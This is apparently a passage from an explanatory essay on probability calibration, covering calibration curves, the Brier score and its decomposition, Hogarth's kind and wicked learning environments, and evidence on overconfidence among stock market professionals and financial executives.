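# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: When Outcome Feedback Produces Calibrated Experts

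## What calibration is, and which professions have it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Calibration matters when people act on an expert's stated confidence, because a patient or an investor who hears "90%" needs to know how far to trust that number. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players have a good record of calibration, while clinicians and stock forecasters mostly do not.

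The usual explanation for why some professions are better calibrated than others is the environment in which they learn. A learning environment is kind when the information people learn from matches the situation in which they will use the lesson. It is wicked when the two don't match because outcomes are missing, misleading or drawn from different cases. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out tomorrow, while a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened next. There are other explanations, and choosing among them requires careful definitions, because "well calibrated" means something narrower than it seems to.

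### Reading a calibration curve

Calibration is a property of a collection of judgments, so one forecast cannot show whether a person is calibrated. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the 70% may still have been exactly right. The standard way to show calibration is a calibration curve. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), describes how to draw one. The researcher gathers many probability judgments on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, sorts them into bins (such as 60% to 69%), calculates the share of each bin that came true, and plots that share against the bin's average stated probability. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

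Overconfidence means being right less often than one's stated probabilities imply. In the reviewers' example, a person who says 80% and is right 70% of the time is overconfident, and one who is right 95% of the time is underconfident. How overconfidence looks on the graph depends on the question. Many experiments ask people to pick one of two answers and then state the probability that their pick is right, so the scale starts at 50% and overconfidence appears as points below the diagonal. When the question is the chance of a fixed event such as rain, the scale runs from 0 to 100% and overconfidence makes the curve too flat, with events given 90% happening less often than that and events given 10% happening more often.

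A rain forecaster whose whole curve lies below the diagonal has a different fault, which is overstating the chance of rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that some early forecasters did this because the public minds carrying an umbrella unnecessarily less than getting soaked, so the cause need not be misplaced certainty.

Small samples can also make a good forecaster look bad. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% on ten independent days will see rain on six or fewer of them about one time in eight. To allow for this, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a study of American rain forecasts, draws a band around the diagonal wide enough to hold 99% of the results that chance alone would produce. It also leaves out any probability that a provider used fewer than 40 times. By its formula, a calibrated forecaster who says 80% on a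 thousand days should see rain on roughly 77% to 83% of them. That range is somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the days as independent and wet days come in runs.

### The Brier score

Curves are hard to rank, so people who compare forecasters usually want one number. The most common is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. He proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because forecasters who knew how their office would grade them could raise their grades by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge.

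In the form now usual, which Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, sets out, the score for one forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − x)²

The Brier score is the average squared error over all forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and one who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so for yes/no events its scores are double and run from 0 to 2. Readers of older papers have to check which version was used. Brier's example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the old scale, which is 0.095 on the new one.

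The squaring is what removes the incentive to hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and announces p. With probability q it rains and the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it stays dry and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this result.

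Many reasonable-looking formulas fail the test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and x, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggerated certainty.

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another well-known one, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If one forecaster gave 10% to an event that then occurred and another gave 1%, the second forecaster's Brier penalty is about a fifth larger (0.98 against 0.81), but the logarithmic penalty is twice as large (4.6 against 2.3). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited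 data, so choosing a rule partly means deciding which errors matter.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, but that belief can still be poor. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events with proper scoring rules, distinguishes two shortfalls that are also useful for thinking about people. A forecaster may lack available information, or may have the information and state a probability that it does not support.

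### Twenty days of rain

For example, suppose the score is computed from twenty daily forecasts. On ten days the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on six of them. On the other ten the forecaster gives a 20% chance, and it rains on two.

In the 80% group, the six wet days each have a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04, and the four dry days each have 0.8², or 0.64, for a sum of 2.80. In the 20% group, the two wet days each have 0.64 and the eight dry days each have 0.04, for a sum of 1.60. The total is 4.40, and dividing it by the twenty days gives a Brier score of 0.22.

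Whether 0.22 is good depends on the weather. Rain fell on eight of the twenty days, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 40%. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts that take this into account:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It is largest when the event happens half the time, and it does not depend on the forecasts.

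Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's forecast probability and how often the event happened, averaged over all days. The gap is zero for the 20% group and 0.2 for the 80% group. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, and because half the days are in the 80% group, the average is 0.02.

Resolution measures how well the forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. It is the average squared distance between the rate of rain in each group and the base rate. Rain fell on 60% of the days in one group and 20% in the other, each 0.2 away from 40%, so resolution is 0.04. It carries a minus sign because it improves the score. The sum is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22, as before. (Murphy called the middle term "reliability", and psychologists often call resolution "discrimination".)

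Another forecaster says 40% on all twenty days. It rains on 40% of them, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the score is 0.24, which is worse. The table adds two more forecasters facing the same weather.

| What the forecaster says | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on ten days, 20% on ten | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 60% on ten days, 20% on ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
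| 40% every day | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% every day | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |

The forecaster in the second row sorts the days into the same groups as the forecaster in the first row and changes only the probability given to the wetter group. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could make that correction without knowing any meteorology. Nobody can do the same for the forecaster who says 40% every day, because those forecasts contain no information about which days will be wet.

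### Calibration and skill

A person can therefore be well calibrated with little skill, or skilled but poorly calibrated. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example from Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky in which a doctor gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor will be almost perfectly calibrated over a career, but parents will learn nothing from the predictions. Conversely, a forecaster who gave a 0% chance of rain before every wet day and a 100% chance before every dry one would have perfect resolution and the worst possible Brier score. A listener who noticed the pattern could reverse each forecast and always know whether it would rain.

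The constant forecaster still has to know the base rate to be right in saying 40% every day. Yates uses loans as an example. Most people have no idea how often borrowers default, and a banker who gave every applicant the same probability would still come much closer to the actual rate than they would.

Raw scores can mislead when base rates differ. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with different patients, the first scoring 0.13 and the second 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, so giving each of them a 10% chance would have scored 0.09. Of the second one's patients, 45% had it, so giving each of them a 45% chance would have scored about 0.25. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than simply using the base rate for every patient, and the second did slightly better. Meteorologists build this comparison into a skill score, the proportion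 by which a forecaster's score improves on the base rate's. The forecaster who said 80% and 20% has a skill score of about 8%.

In real forecasting, most of the skill can come from resolution. Bickel and colleagues found that in the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts, the gain from resolution was about ten times the loss from miscalibration. Yates suspected as early as 1982 that psychologists were concentrating on calibration at the expense of more important qualities. The suspicion seems fair, and it affects how to read any claim that experts are calibrated. Calibrated experts give probabilities that match how often events occur, but they may still know little about what they are forecasting.

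### Two kinds of feedback

Explanations of calibration rely heavily on the word "feedback", which can mean at least two things. Onkal and Muradoglu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, define outcome feedback as information about whether a predicted event happened. Performance feedback is information about how accurate the forecaster's predictions have been, and producing it requires both the predictions and the outcomes. The forecaster in the example gets outcome feedback each evening by looking out of the window. The forecaster would get performance feedback from a colleague's table showing that it rained on 60% of the days given an 80% chance of rain.

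Both rest on the same twenty facts, but they are not equally easy to learn from. A dry day after an 80% forecast of rain doesn't show a mistake, since a calibrated forecaster should expect one such day in five to be dry. To discover miscalibration from outcomes alone, the forecaster would have to remember each stated probability, group the days by it and count how often it rained. A professional who never put a number on the judgment can't make this check.

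Stone and Opel distinguish a further kind, environmental feedback, which is information about the task itself. They give the example of telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. This could improve the doctor's resolution, the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, without revealing whether the doctor's "90%" is too high. Performance feedback can be subdivided as well. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Onkal, 1992) tested feedback about calibration separately from feedback about resolution. Crediting an expert's calibration to "good feedback" therefore leaves unclear which of these kinds the expert received.

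### Four professions

The standard list of calibrated experts is short and has changed little. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, names expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters as people who show little overconfidence, and notes that all receive regular feedback. *Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide for decision makers, still offers bridge players and weather forecasters as proof that calibration is possible, and adds superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. By contrast, Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced clinical psychologists were overconfident. Onkal and Muradoglu cite earlier work in which forecasts of stock-price changes were quite inaccurate, although the forecasters were students.

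Weather forecasters, bridge players, clinicians and stock forecasters all spend years making judgments under uncertainty. The puzzle is why experience seems to have taught only the weather forecasters and bridge players to give probabilities that match how often events occur.

There are four possible explanations for why some professions are better calibrated than others, and more than one could be right. The feedback explanation is that frequent, prompt and unambiguous outcomes teach people how far to trust their own judgment, and that clinicians and stock forecasters don't get enough of them. The predictability explanation is that professions differ in validity, which is how reliably the available cues predict the outcome. Today's atmosphere holds good clues to tomorrow's rain, but today's share prices may already reflect most of what anyone knows about tomorrow's. The third explanation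 is practice with probabilities. Weather forecasters give numerical chances every working day and bridge players constantly estimate odds, whereas a doctor can go through a career without stating a percentage. The measurement explanation is that researchers create part of the difference through the questions and cases they choose. For example, a quiz can have so many trick questions that nobody who takes it could appear calibrated.

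## Kind and wicked learning environments, and the view that feedback decides

The feedback explanation is the most familiar of the four. In its strong form, it is a claim about environments more than about people. On this view, among equally able people, only those who see a full and representative set of outcomes, rather than a partial or distorted one, will learn how far to trust their own judgment.

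Many people who never find out whether they were right become very confident, though they might reasonably stay unsure of themselves. The explanation has to account for this confidence as well as their ignorance.

### How confidence survives poor judgment

*Confidence in Judgment* (1978), by Einhorn and Hogarth of the University of Chicago, tried to explain why people are confident in poor judgments. Studies of clinical judgment and probability estimation had found that experts and non-experts alike judged poorly, in some clinical settings with no predictive ability at all, yet were very confident in their judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth looked for the cause in how people who judge in order to act, such as an employer deciding whom to hire, learn about outcomes.

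Such decisions hinder learning in two ways. First, they hide some outcomes. An employer who turns down an applicant doesn't see how that person would have done. This is selective feedback, in which the judge sees outcomes for only some cases, often because of the judge's own decisions. Second, acting on a decision changes outcomes, which is called a treatment effect. A new employee gets training, and later success may owe more to that training than to the employer's skill at choosing applicants.

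Suppose an interviewer cannot tell good applicants from bad ones. A hundred people apply, and half would succeed in the job without training. The interviewer hires 20. Since the choice is effectively random, about 10 of the 20 would have succeeded untrained. The firm then trains all 20, which raises the success rate to 80%, so 16 do well. The interviewer sees 16 successes and 4 failures, and never hears about the other 80 applicants again. If the firm had hired and trained those 80, about 64 would have done well too.

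A record of 16 successes in 20 is also what two quite different interviewers would see.

| Interviewer and job | Successes among the 20 hired | Successes the 80 rejected would have had |
|---|---|---|
| No skill; half would succeed untrained; training lifts this to 80% | 16 | 64 |
| No skill; 80% would succeed untrained; no training | 16 | 64 |
| Real skill; half would succeed untrained; no training | 16 | 34 |

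The skilled interviewer differs from the other two only in the last column, which none of the three ever sees. An interviewer's success rate also depends on the number of vacancies. The skilled interviewer has an 80% success rate when hiring 20 people, but with the same skill would have a 50% rate if the firm needed all 100.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a review of research on judgment and choice, describes how base rates, selection ratios (the share of candidates accepted) and treatment effects can combine in this way to reward people in spite of their judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 paper included a formal model that generated outcomes from these variables and the validity of the judgment. Under a wide range of conditions, people in the model could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment. The model shows that the mechanism can work, but not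 how many real interviewers are in this position.

When the unskilled interviewer says that a new employee has an 80% chance of succeeding, the forecast is well calibrated, because the firm will keep training its new employees and about 80% of them will succeed. The interviewer goes wrong by drawing other conclusions from the same record, such as that most of the rejected applicants would have failed. Another mistake is to conclude that 80% of the interviewer's hires would also succeed at a firm with no training programme, where the true figure would be 50%.

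Memory may make matters worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered outcomes as counts rather than probabilities. Turning a count into a probability takes extra effort, because a person must also attend to the times when the event did not happen. An interviewer can easily recall a dozen successful hires without knowing what proportion of all hires they make up.

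The problem can be expensive to fix, even for someone who knows about it. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. If better service brings bigger tips, his tips will seem to confirm his predictions whether or not he can tell who is generous. He could test himself by serving some supposed big tippers badly and some supposed poor tippers well, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him money.

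The interviewers face the same choice. Each could test their judgment by hiring 20 people at random from the rejected pile. For the unskilled interviewer in the first row, about 16 of them would succeed, as many as before, so the firm would lose nothing by running the test. For the skilled one, only 8 or 9 would succeed, and the firm would lose 7 or 8 good employees to learn that its interviewer's judgment was sound. People who trust their judgment therefore have a reason that seems sensible for never testing it.

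### What people do about outcomes they cannot see

The argument so far assumes that people fail to allow for missing outcomes. Someone who understood the hiring process could discount the 16 successes, but experiments suggest that many people don't make this kind of correction. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke gave participants information that a selection process had filtered. A substantial fraction of them ignored what was missing and took the average of the visible sample as the average of the whole population.

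The same neglect can distort investment decisions. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, ran an investment game in which people could learn from the outcomes of others' investments. They found strong evidence that players ignored the selection behind those outcomes and became too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. This makes sense because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the projects they carry out make projects in general look better than they are.

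Yet selective feedback does not always do damage. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that learning a simple decision task from selective and biased feedback did not impair people's performance. Participants had reconstructed their experience using general knowledge of the task, rather than merely storing the outcomes they saw. Three further experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported the explanation that when people don't see an outcome, they remember the case as having turned out the way they think most likely.

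This habit should help people whose guesses are roughly right, but it could badly mislead the unskilled interviewer. Suppose the interviewer expected all 80 rejected applicants to fail and remembers them as failures. With the 16 successful hires, the interviewer would count 96 correct judgments out of 100. In fact, 64 of the 80 would have succeeded with training, so the interviewer was right about 16 of them and 32 of the 100 overall. The experiments did not test this consequence, but it would explain how a lack of feedback can feel like confirmation. The experiments also complicate the feedback view, because whether missing outcomes do harm seems to depend partly on what the person already knows.

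### Hogarth's distinction and the typhoid doctor

Hogarth named kind and wicked learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) restates the distinction. People in kind environments receive accurate and timely feedback, while in wicked environments feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in answers that are badly wrong.

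Hogarth studied intuition, by which he meant judgments that people reach with little effort and usually without knowing how. He argued that people acquire many of their intuitions without trying to, which makes it hard for them to notice when they have learned the wrong lesson. For example, when you smile at an acquaintance who smiles back, the smile feels like evidence that the acquaintance likes you, though you may have caused it by smiling first.

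Feedback can also be missing. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an article from a business publication, quotes the book's example of hospital emergency rooms. Patients with minor injuries go home and see their own doctors, while seriously ill patients move to another ward. The emergency staff see what happens in the next few hours but rarely learn how the treatment turned out.

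Misleading feedback is more troublesome, and Hogarth introduced wicked environments with an example of it from the medical author Lewis Thomas, which *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would develop typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was spreading typhoid with his hands.

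This is an anecdote from a memoir and no evidence of how common such cases are, but it shows a gap in the usual explanation of calibration. The physician's feedback was frequent, unambiguous and quick enough to make his reputation, but all of it confirmed a false theory. His forecasts were even calibrated, in the sense that patients he was certain about did develop typhoid, so a calibration curve would have shown no error. His mistake would have become apparent only if he had started washing his hands. For outcomes to teach a judge anything about the judgment, they must arrive quickly and clearly, and they must also not depend on what the judge did.

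### The two settings

The 2001 distinction rests on the quality of feedback. In 2015, Hogarth and colleagues based it instead on a more general comparison between two settings. A person gathers information about how things are related in the learning setting, then uses it to predict or choose in the target setting. The environment is kind when the two settings match.

Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose among job candidates. The learning setting consists of past applicants, with their scores and later performance, and the target setting consists of the present candidates. The manager must also have some idea, perhaps unspoken, of which past applicants are relevant to the present choice. The framework has six cases, and the first two are kind.

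| How the settings relate | What it looks like in hiring |
|---|---|
| A. They match | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B. They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C. The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | The firm never hired low scorers, so the manager has no record of how they perform |
| D. The target setting is only a part of the learning setting | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know it |
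| E. The settings overlap, but each contains something the other lacks | The people the firm selects get special help, such as excellent mentors, which inflates their performance |
| F. The settings have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance |

Case C covers survivorship bias. For example, failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so people who look at existing businesses may overestimate the chance that a new one will succeed. Case C can also arise when someone has to predict beyond the range of past data, even if their own decisions did not cause the problem. Case D can arise from an unnoticed change alone. In the hiring version, a local university has lowered its admission standards, and its best graduates are no longer as good as they were.

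Case E includes self-fulfilling prophecies and situations that combine C and D. The record of the interviewer who hired 20 people leaves out the rejected applicants (case C), and training has altered the results of those hired (case E).

An environment that keeps changing is probably wicked too, but it need not be if the changes are predictable. Weather changes with the seasons, for example, and anyone who has lived through a few years can learn the cycle and allow for it.

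Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, argue that many errors occur because people assume that the setting they learned in matches the one where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that people assume this because it takes little thought and is often good enough when they need only a rough direction. They also suggest that even someone who knows that cases are missing may not know what to do, because there is no agreed way to correct for outcomes that nobody has seen.

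### Noise and distortion

The six cases affect confidence differently. Case B is the important one for calibration because it is kind despite including a great deal of error.

Suppose that 70% of high scorers do well, and that this rate stays the same for new hires. A manager who gives each high scorer a 70% chance of doing well is perfectly calibrated, even though three in ten will fail. Random error limits resolution, because the manager can't tell which ones will fail, but it doesn't bias the stated probabilities. About one new manager in six will see their first five high scorers all succeed and may conclude that high scorers never fail, but further hires will correct that.

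More cases don't correct a systematic mismatch. If the unskilled interviewer hires 1,000 people over a career, about 800 of them will succeed. This hiring record is fifty times as long as before, but it is no better evidence that the interviewer can recognize talent. The interviewer can become more confident with experience without gaining any skill.

Whether a systematic mismatch makes a forecast wrong depends on what the person uses the lesson for. In Case D, suppose high scorers once made up half of all applicants and succeeded 80% of the time, while low scorers succeeded 40% of the time, so that 60% of applicants overall could do the job. Now only low scorers apply. A manager who still says that 60% of applicants could do the job is 20 points too high, but one who forecasts from each applicant's score will say 40% and be right, even without noticing the change.

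The same goes for case C, which does no harm to a manager who makes predictions only about high scorers, and for case E, as long as the special help continues. In case F the manager has learned nothing relevant. A manager who predicted the base rate for every candidate would still be calibrated, but one who believes that appearance is predictive will give handsome candidates too high a probability and plain ones too low.

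Whether experience is "wicked" therefore depends on what it is used to judge, so the label is too coarse for a whole profession. The unskilled interviewer's experience is a sound basis for predicting how the firm's trained employees will do, but a bad one for judging how rejected applicants would have done.

A wicked environment can also produce too little confidence. Hogarth and colleagues include the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid something that has hurt them once. If a new process works 70% of the time, three in ten managers who try it will get a bad result the first time, and those who then drop it will go on believing that it doesn't work. Too much optimism would correct itself, because managers who overrated the process would keep using it and seeing the results. Managers can also underrate their staff, because they notice when an employee falls short of a task but seldom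 see how much more an employee who finishes it could have done.

### Does a kind environment guarantee accuracy?

The view that feedback decides is that people in wicked environments can't become accurate and people in kind ones will. Hogarth and colleagues defend the first claim, calling a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate judgment. Taken literally, this is too strong. The typhoid doctor's forecasts were accurate as long as he kept touching tongues, and the participants in *Constructivist Coding* did well with biased feedback. A more defensible version is that someone whose experience doesn't match the task needs another source of knowledge, such as an understanding of what is missing from that experience, and that many people don't have one.

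Hogarth and colleagues do not claim that a kind environment is enough. When the learning and target settings match, they attribute any remaining errors to the person, who may, for instance, add pieces of information that should be multiplied. Their view is therefore compatible with other explanations of good calibration, such as practice with probabilities.

The idea that kind environments help has some experimental support. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer simulated probability problems that people typically get wrong. Participants watched the simulated outcomes one at a time, so what they learned from matched what they had to judge. Their answers were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn probabilities from outcomes, but it doesn't show that they learn calibration. Participants were estimating how often something happens, which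 is easier than judging how often their own opinions are right, and their confidence in good answers doesn't show whether they would have been less confident in bad ones.

### Can anyone identify a wicked environment beforehand?

A sceptic may suspect that the explanation is circular. If we call an environment kind because its experts turn out to be calibrated, and wicked because they turn out to be overconfident, the two words only rename the results.

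The reply is that anyone can compare the settings without knowing how the experts perform. In the hiring example, the firm follows up only the applicants it hires, and it trains all of them. From these two facts, one can predict that the interviewer's record will exaggerate the interviewer's skill, before seeing any performance reviews. One can also predict that hiring some applicants at random would help, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

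Hogarth's 2001 book lists questions for people to ask about their own judgments, which Commoncog reproduces. He asks how often they have made this kind of judgment before and whether they really know their track record. He also asks whether the feedback was clear, how soon it came, whether a self-fulfilling prophecy or some other action could have biased it, and how large a part luck played. The typhoid doctor could have answered most of these to his own satisfaction. Only the question about self-fulfilling prophecies might have saved some patients, and only if he had suspected that his own hands were spreading the disease.

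The reply succeeds in simple cases but leaves two difficulties. The list begins by asking people to compare their situation with known examples, such as the professional tennis player (kind) and the emergency-room physician (wicked). This brings back some of the circularity if the examples were labeled according to how well the experts performed. The larger difficulty is that environments vary in how kind they are, and nobody has a scale for measuring this. Hogarth and colleagues aimed only to classify environments. Real jobs have clear feedback on some judgments and poor feedback on others, so a person who already knows which professions are calibrated can find reasons to call each one kind or wicked. A fair test would have raters score the feedback in each profession without knowing the calibration results. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from changing the feedback and seeing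 whether calibration changes.

### Kind, easy and well structured

In this framework, whether an environment is kind is separate from how easy it is to make accurate predictions there, although people often use "kind" to mean "easy". Hogarth and colleagues point out that, with enough random error, a person in a kind environment may predict worse than a person in a wicked one. For example, someone who calls coin tosses and sees every result is in a perfectly kind environment but will still be wrong about half the time, however long they practice. A personnel manager who has an excellent test but has never seen how low scorers perform is in a wicked environment (case C) and may still be right about most candidates.

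The kindness of a learning environment is also separate from how well structured the subject is. Commoncog borrows a definition from research on how people learn complex subjects, in which a domain is ill structured if the same concept shows up very differently from case to case. Two heart attacks may have little in common on the surface, whereas the same method solves every quadratic equation. But an algebra student whose teacher never marks the homework is learning a well-structured subject in a wicked environment. Estimating how long a new software feature will take is an ill-structured task, because every feature poses its own problems, but engineers can make their environment kinder by writing down each estimate and later comparing it with the actual time.

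Commoncog concludes that people can improve their learning environment even when they can't change their field. It notes that many investors keep journals of what they thought when they made each decision, to review once the results come in. This seems right about feedback. A journal can keep an investor from misremembering a forecast and can supply the stated probabilities that calibration requires, though it cannot make share prices easier to predict.

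Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, whereas Kahneman and Klein treat predictability and the opportunity to learn as separate requirements for skilled intuition. Separating the two seems right, at least for calibration. Someone who predicts coin tosses can learn from the results to say "50%", and will then be as well calibrated as a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. Anyone who thinks feedback determines calibration has to explain why people who predict something nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss so often fail to learn to express that uncertainty.

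## Predictability, and the case of stock forecasters

According to the predictability view, people who forecast something close to a coin toss learn little from the outcomes, however quick and clear the feedback is. On this view, expertise depends first on a regular environment and then on good feedback. Stock forecasters are a useful test because they get prompt, undisputed feedback on something very hard to predict. If feedback were enough, they should be about as well calibrated as weather forecasters.

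### Regularity before feedback

The best-known statement of this view is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only if the environment offers valid cues and people have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

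One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they relied on, some of which were new to the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein treat this kind of intuition as recognition, in which the signs a nurse sees bring similar past cases to mind. It works only because the signs come before the infection. Otherwise, remembering past cases wouldn't help a nurse predict which infant would fall ill.

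Cues can be valid even when they don't make the outcome certain. Kahneman and Klein count bridge and poker as high-validity games because a skilled player can recognize favorable bets and will do better over many hands, even though nobody knows how the next cards will fall. They contrast these games with zero-validity environments, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and give the future value of individual stocks and long-term political events as examples.

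Kahneman and Klein can defend the label for stocks without looking at how well forecasters perform. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would buy it until the price reflected that information. Their case for politics is weaker because it rests on Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that nobody can forecast such events. They may be right, but they are inferring what the environment is like from the experts' failure, and calling an environment "wicked" risks the same circular reasoning.

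### Expert at some tasks and not at others

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert at only some of the things they do, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but be unable to tell whether its stock is underpriced, since that also depends on what other investors have already worked out.

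Fractionated expertise can cause overconfidence, because people may carry their confidence over from one task to another. Finance professionals get ample feedback on the short-term tasks they do well, but feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. An analyst who has been right about a firm's sales for years may feel just as sure about its share price.

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier compared occupations. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on experts in fields such as physics. Kahneman and Klein summarize his lists of occupations.

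| How experienced people performed | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Well | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poorly | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Well at some tasks, poorly at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

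Shanteau compared the work in the occupations and found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when what they were judging stayed the same while they studied it.

The lists describe how good people are at their work, not how well calibrated they are. They also can't show which feature matters most, because favorable features tend to occur together. A soil judge examines something that doesn't change, has regular properties and can be tested in a laboratory. An admissions officer has none of these advantages and never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Stockbrokers are a more informative case, because share prices are hard to predict but brokers can look up the price of any share they have forecast.

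### What professionals expect from the market

Torngren and Montgomery (2004), in *Worse Than Chance?*, compared 43 stock market professionals with 63 laypeople across two small studies. Participants made thirty-day forecasts for twenty stocks and estimated how large their own errors and the other group's would be. Both groups expected the professionals' errors to be half the size of the laypeople's. Both groups' errors were actually about as large as they had expected the laypeople's to be.

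Participants also had to pick the better performer of two stocks and estimate their own accuracy. Both groups were overconfident, and the professionals picked correctly only 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The title's suggestion that they were worse than chance probably shouldn't be taken literally, because with so few stocks and such a short period, one surprise in the market could make most of the professionals wrong together. It is safer to conclude that they showed no skill at this task but believed they had some.

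*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) is a much larger study of forecasts about the market as a whole. It used 40 quarterly surveys of American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, from between 2001 and 2011. Each executive forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the executives were calibrated, the return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so for 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

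This result is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the executives in a survey were predicting the same return and the one-year periods overlapped. The data cover only about ten separate years. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and estimated the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, at 7.8 percentage points. The 44-point shortfall is more than five times that.

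The executives' ranges were too narrow. The average range ran from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns ran from a loss of 13.4% to a gain of 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. Narrow ranges would have been reasonable if the executives could tell good years from bad ones, but their forecasts had no significant relation to actual returns.

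Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges. In one survey, the executives had to work out, without a calculator, how many years a dollar would take to grow to a million if it doubled every year. (The answer is 20.) Those whose answers were further off did not give noticeably narrower ranges.

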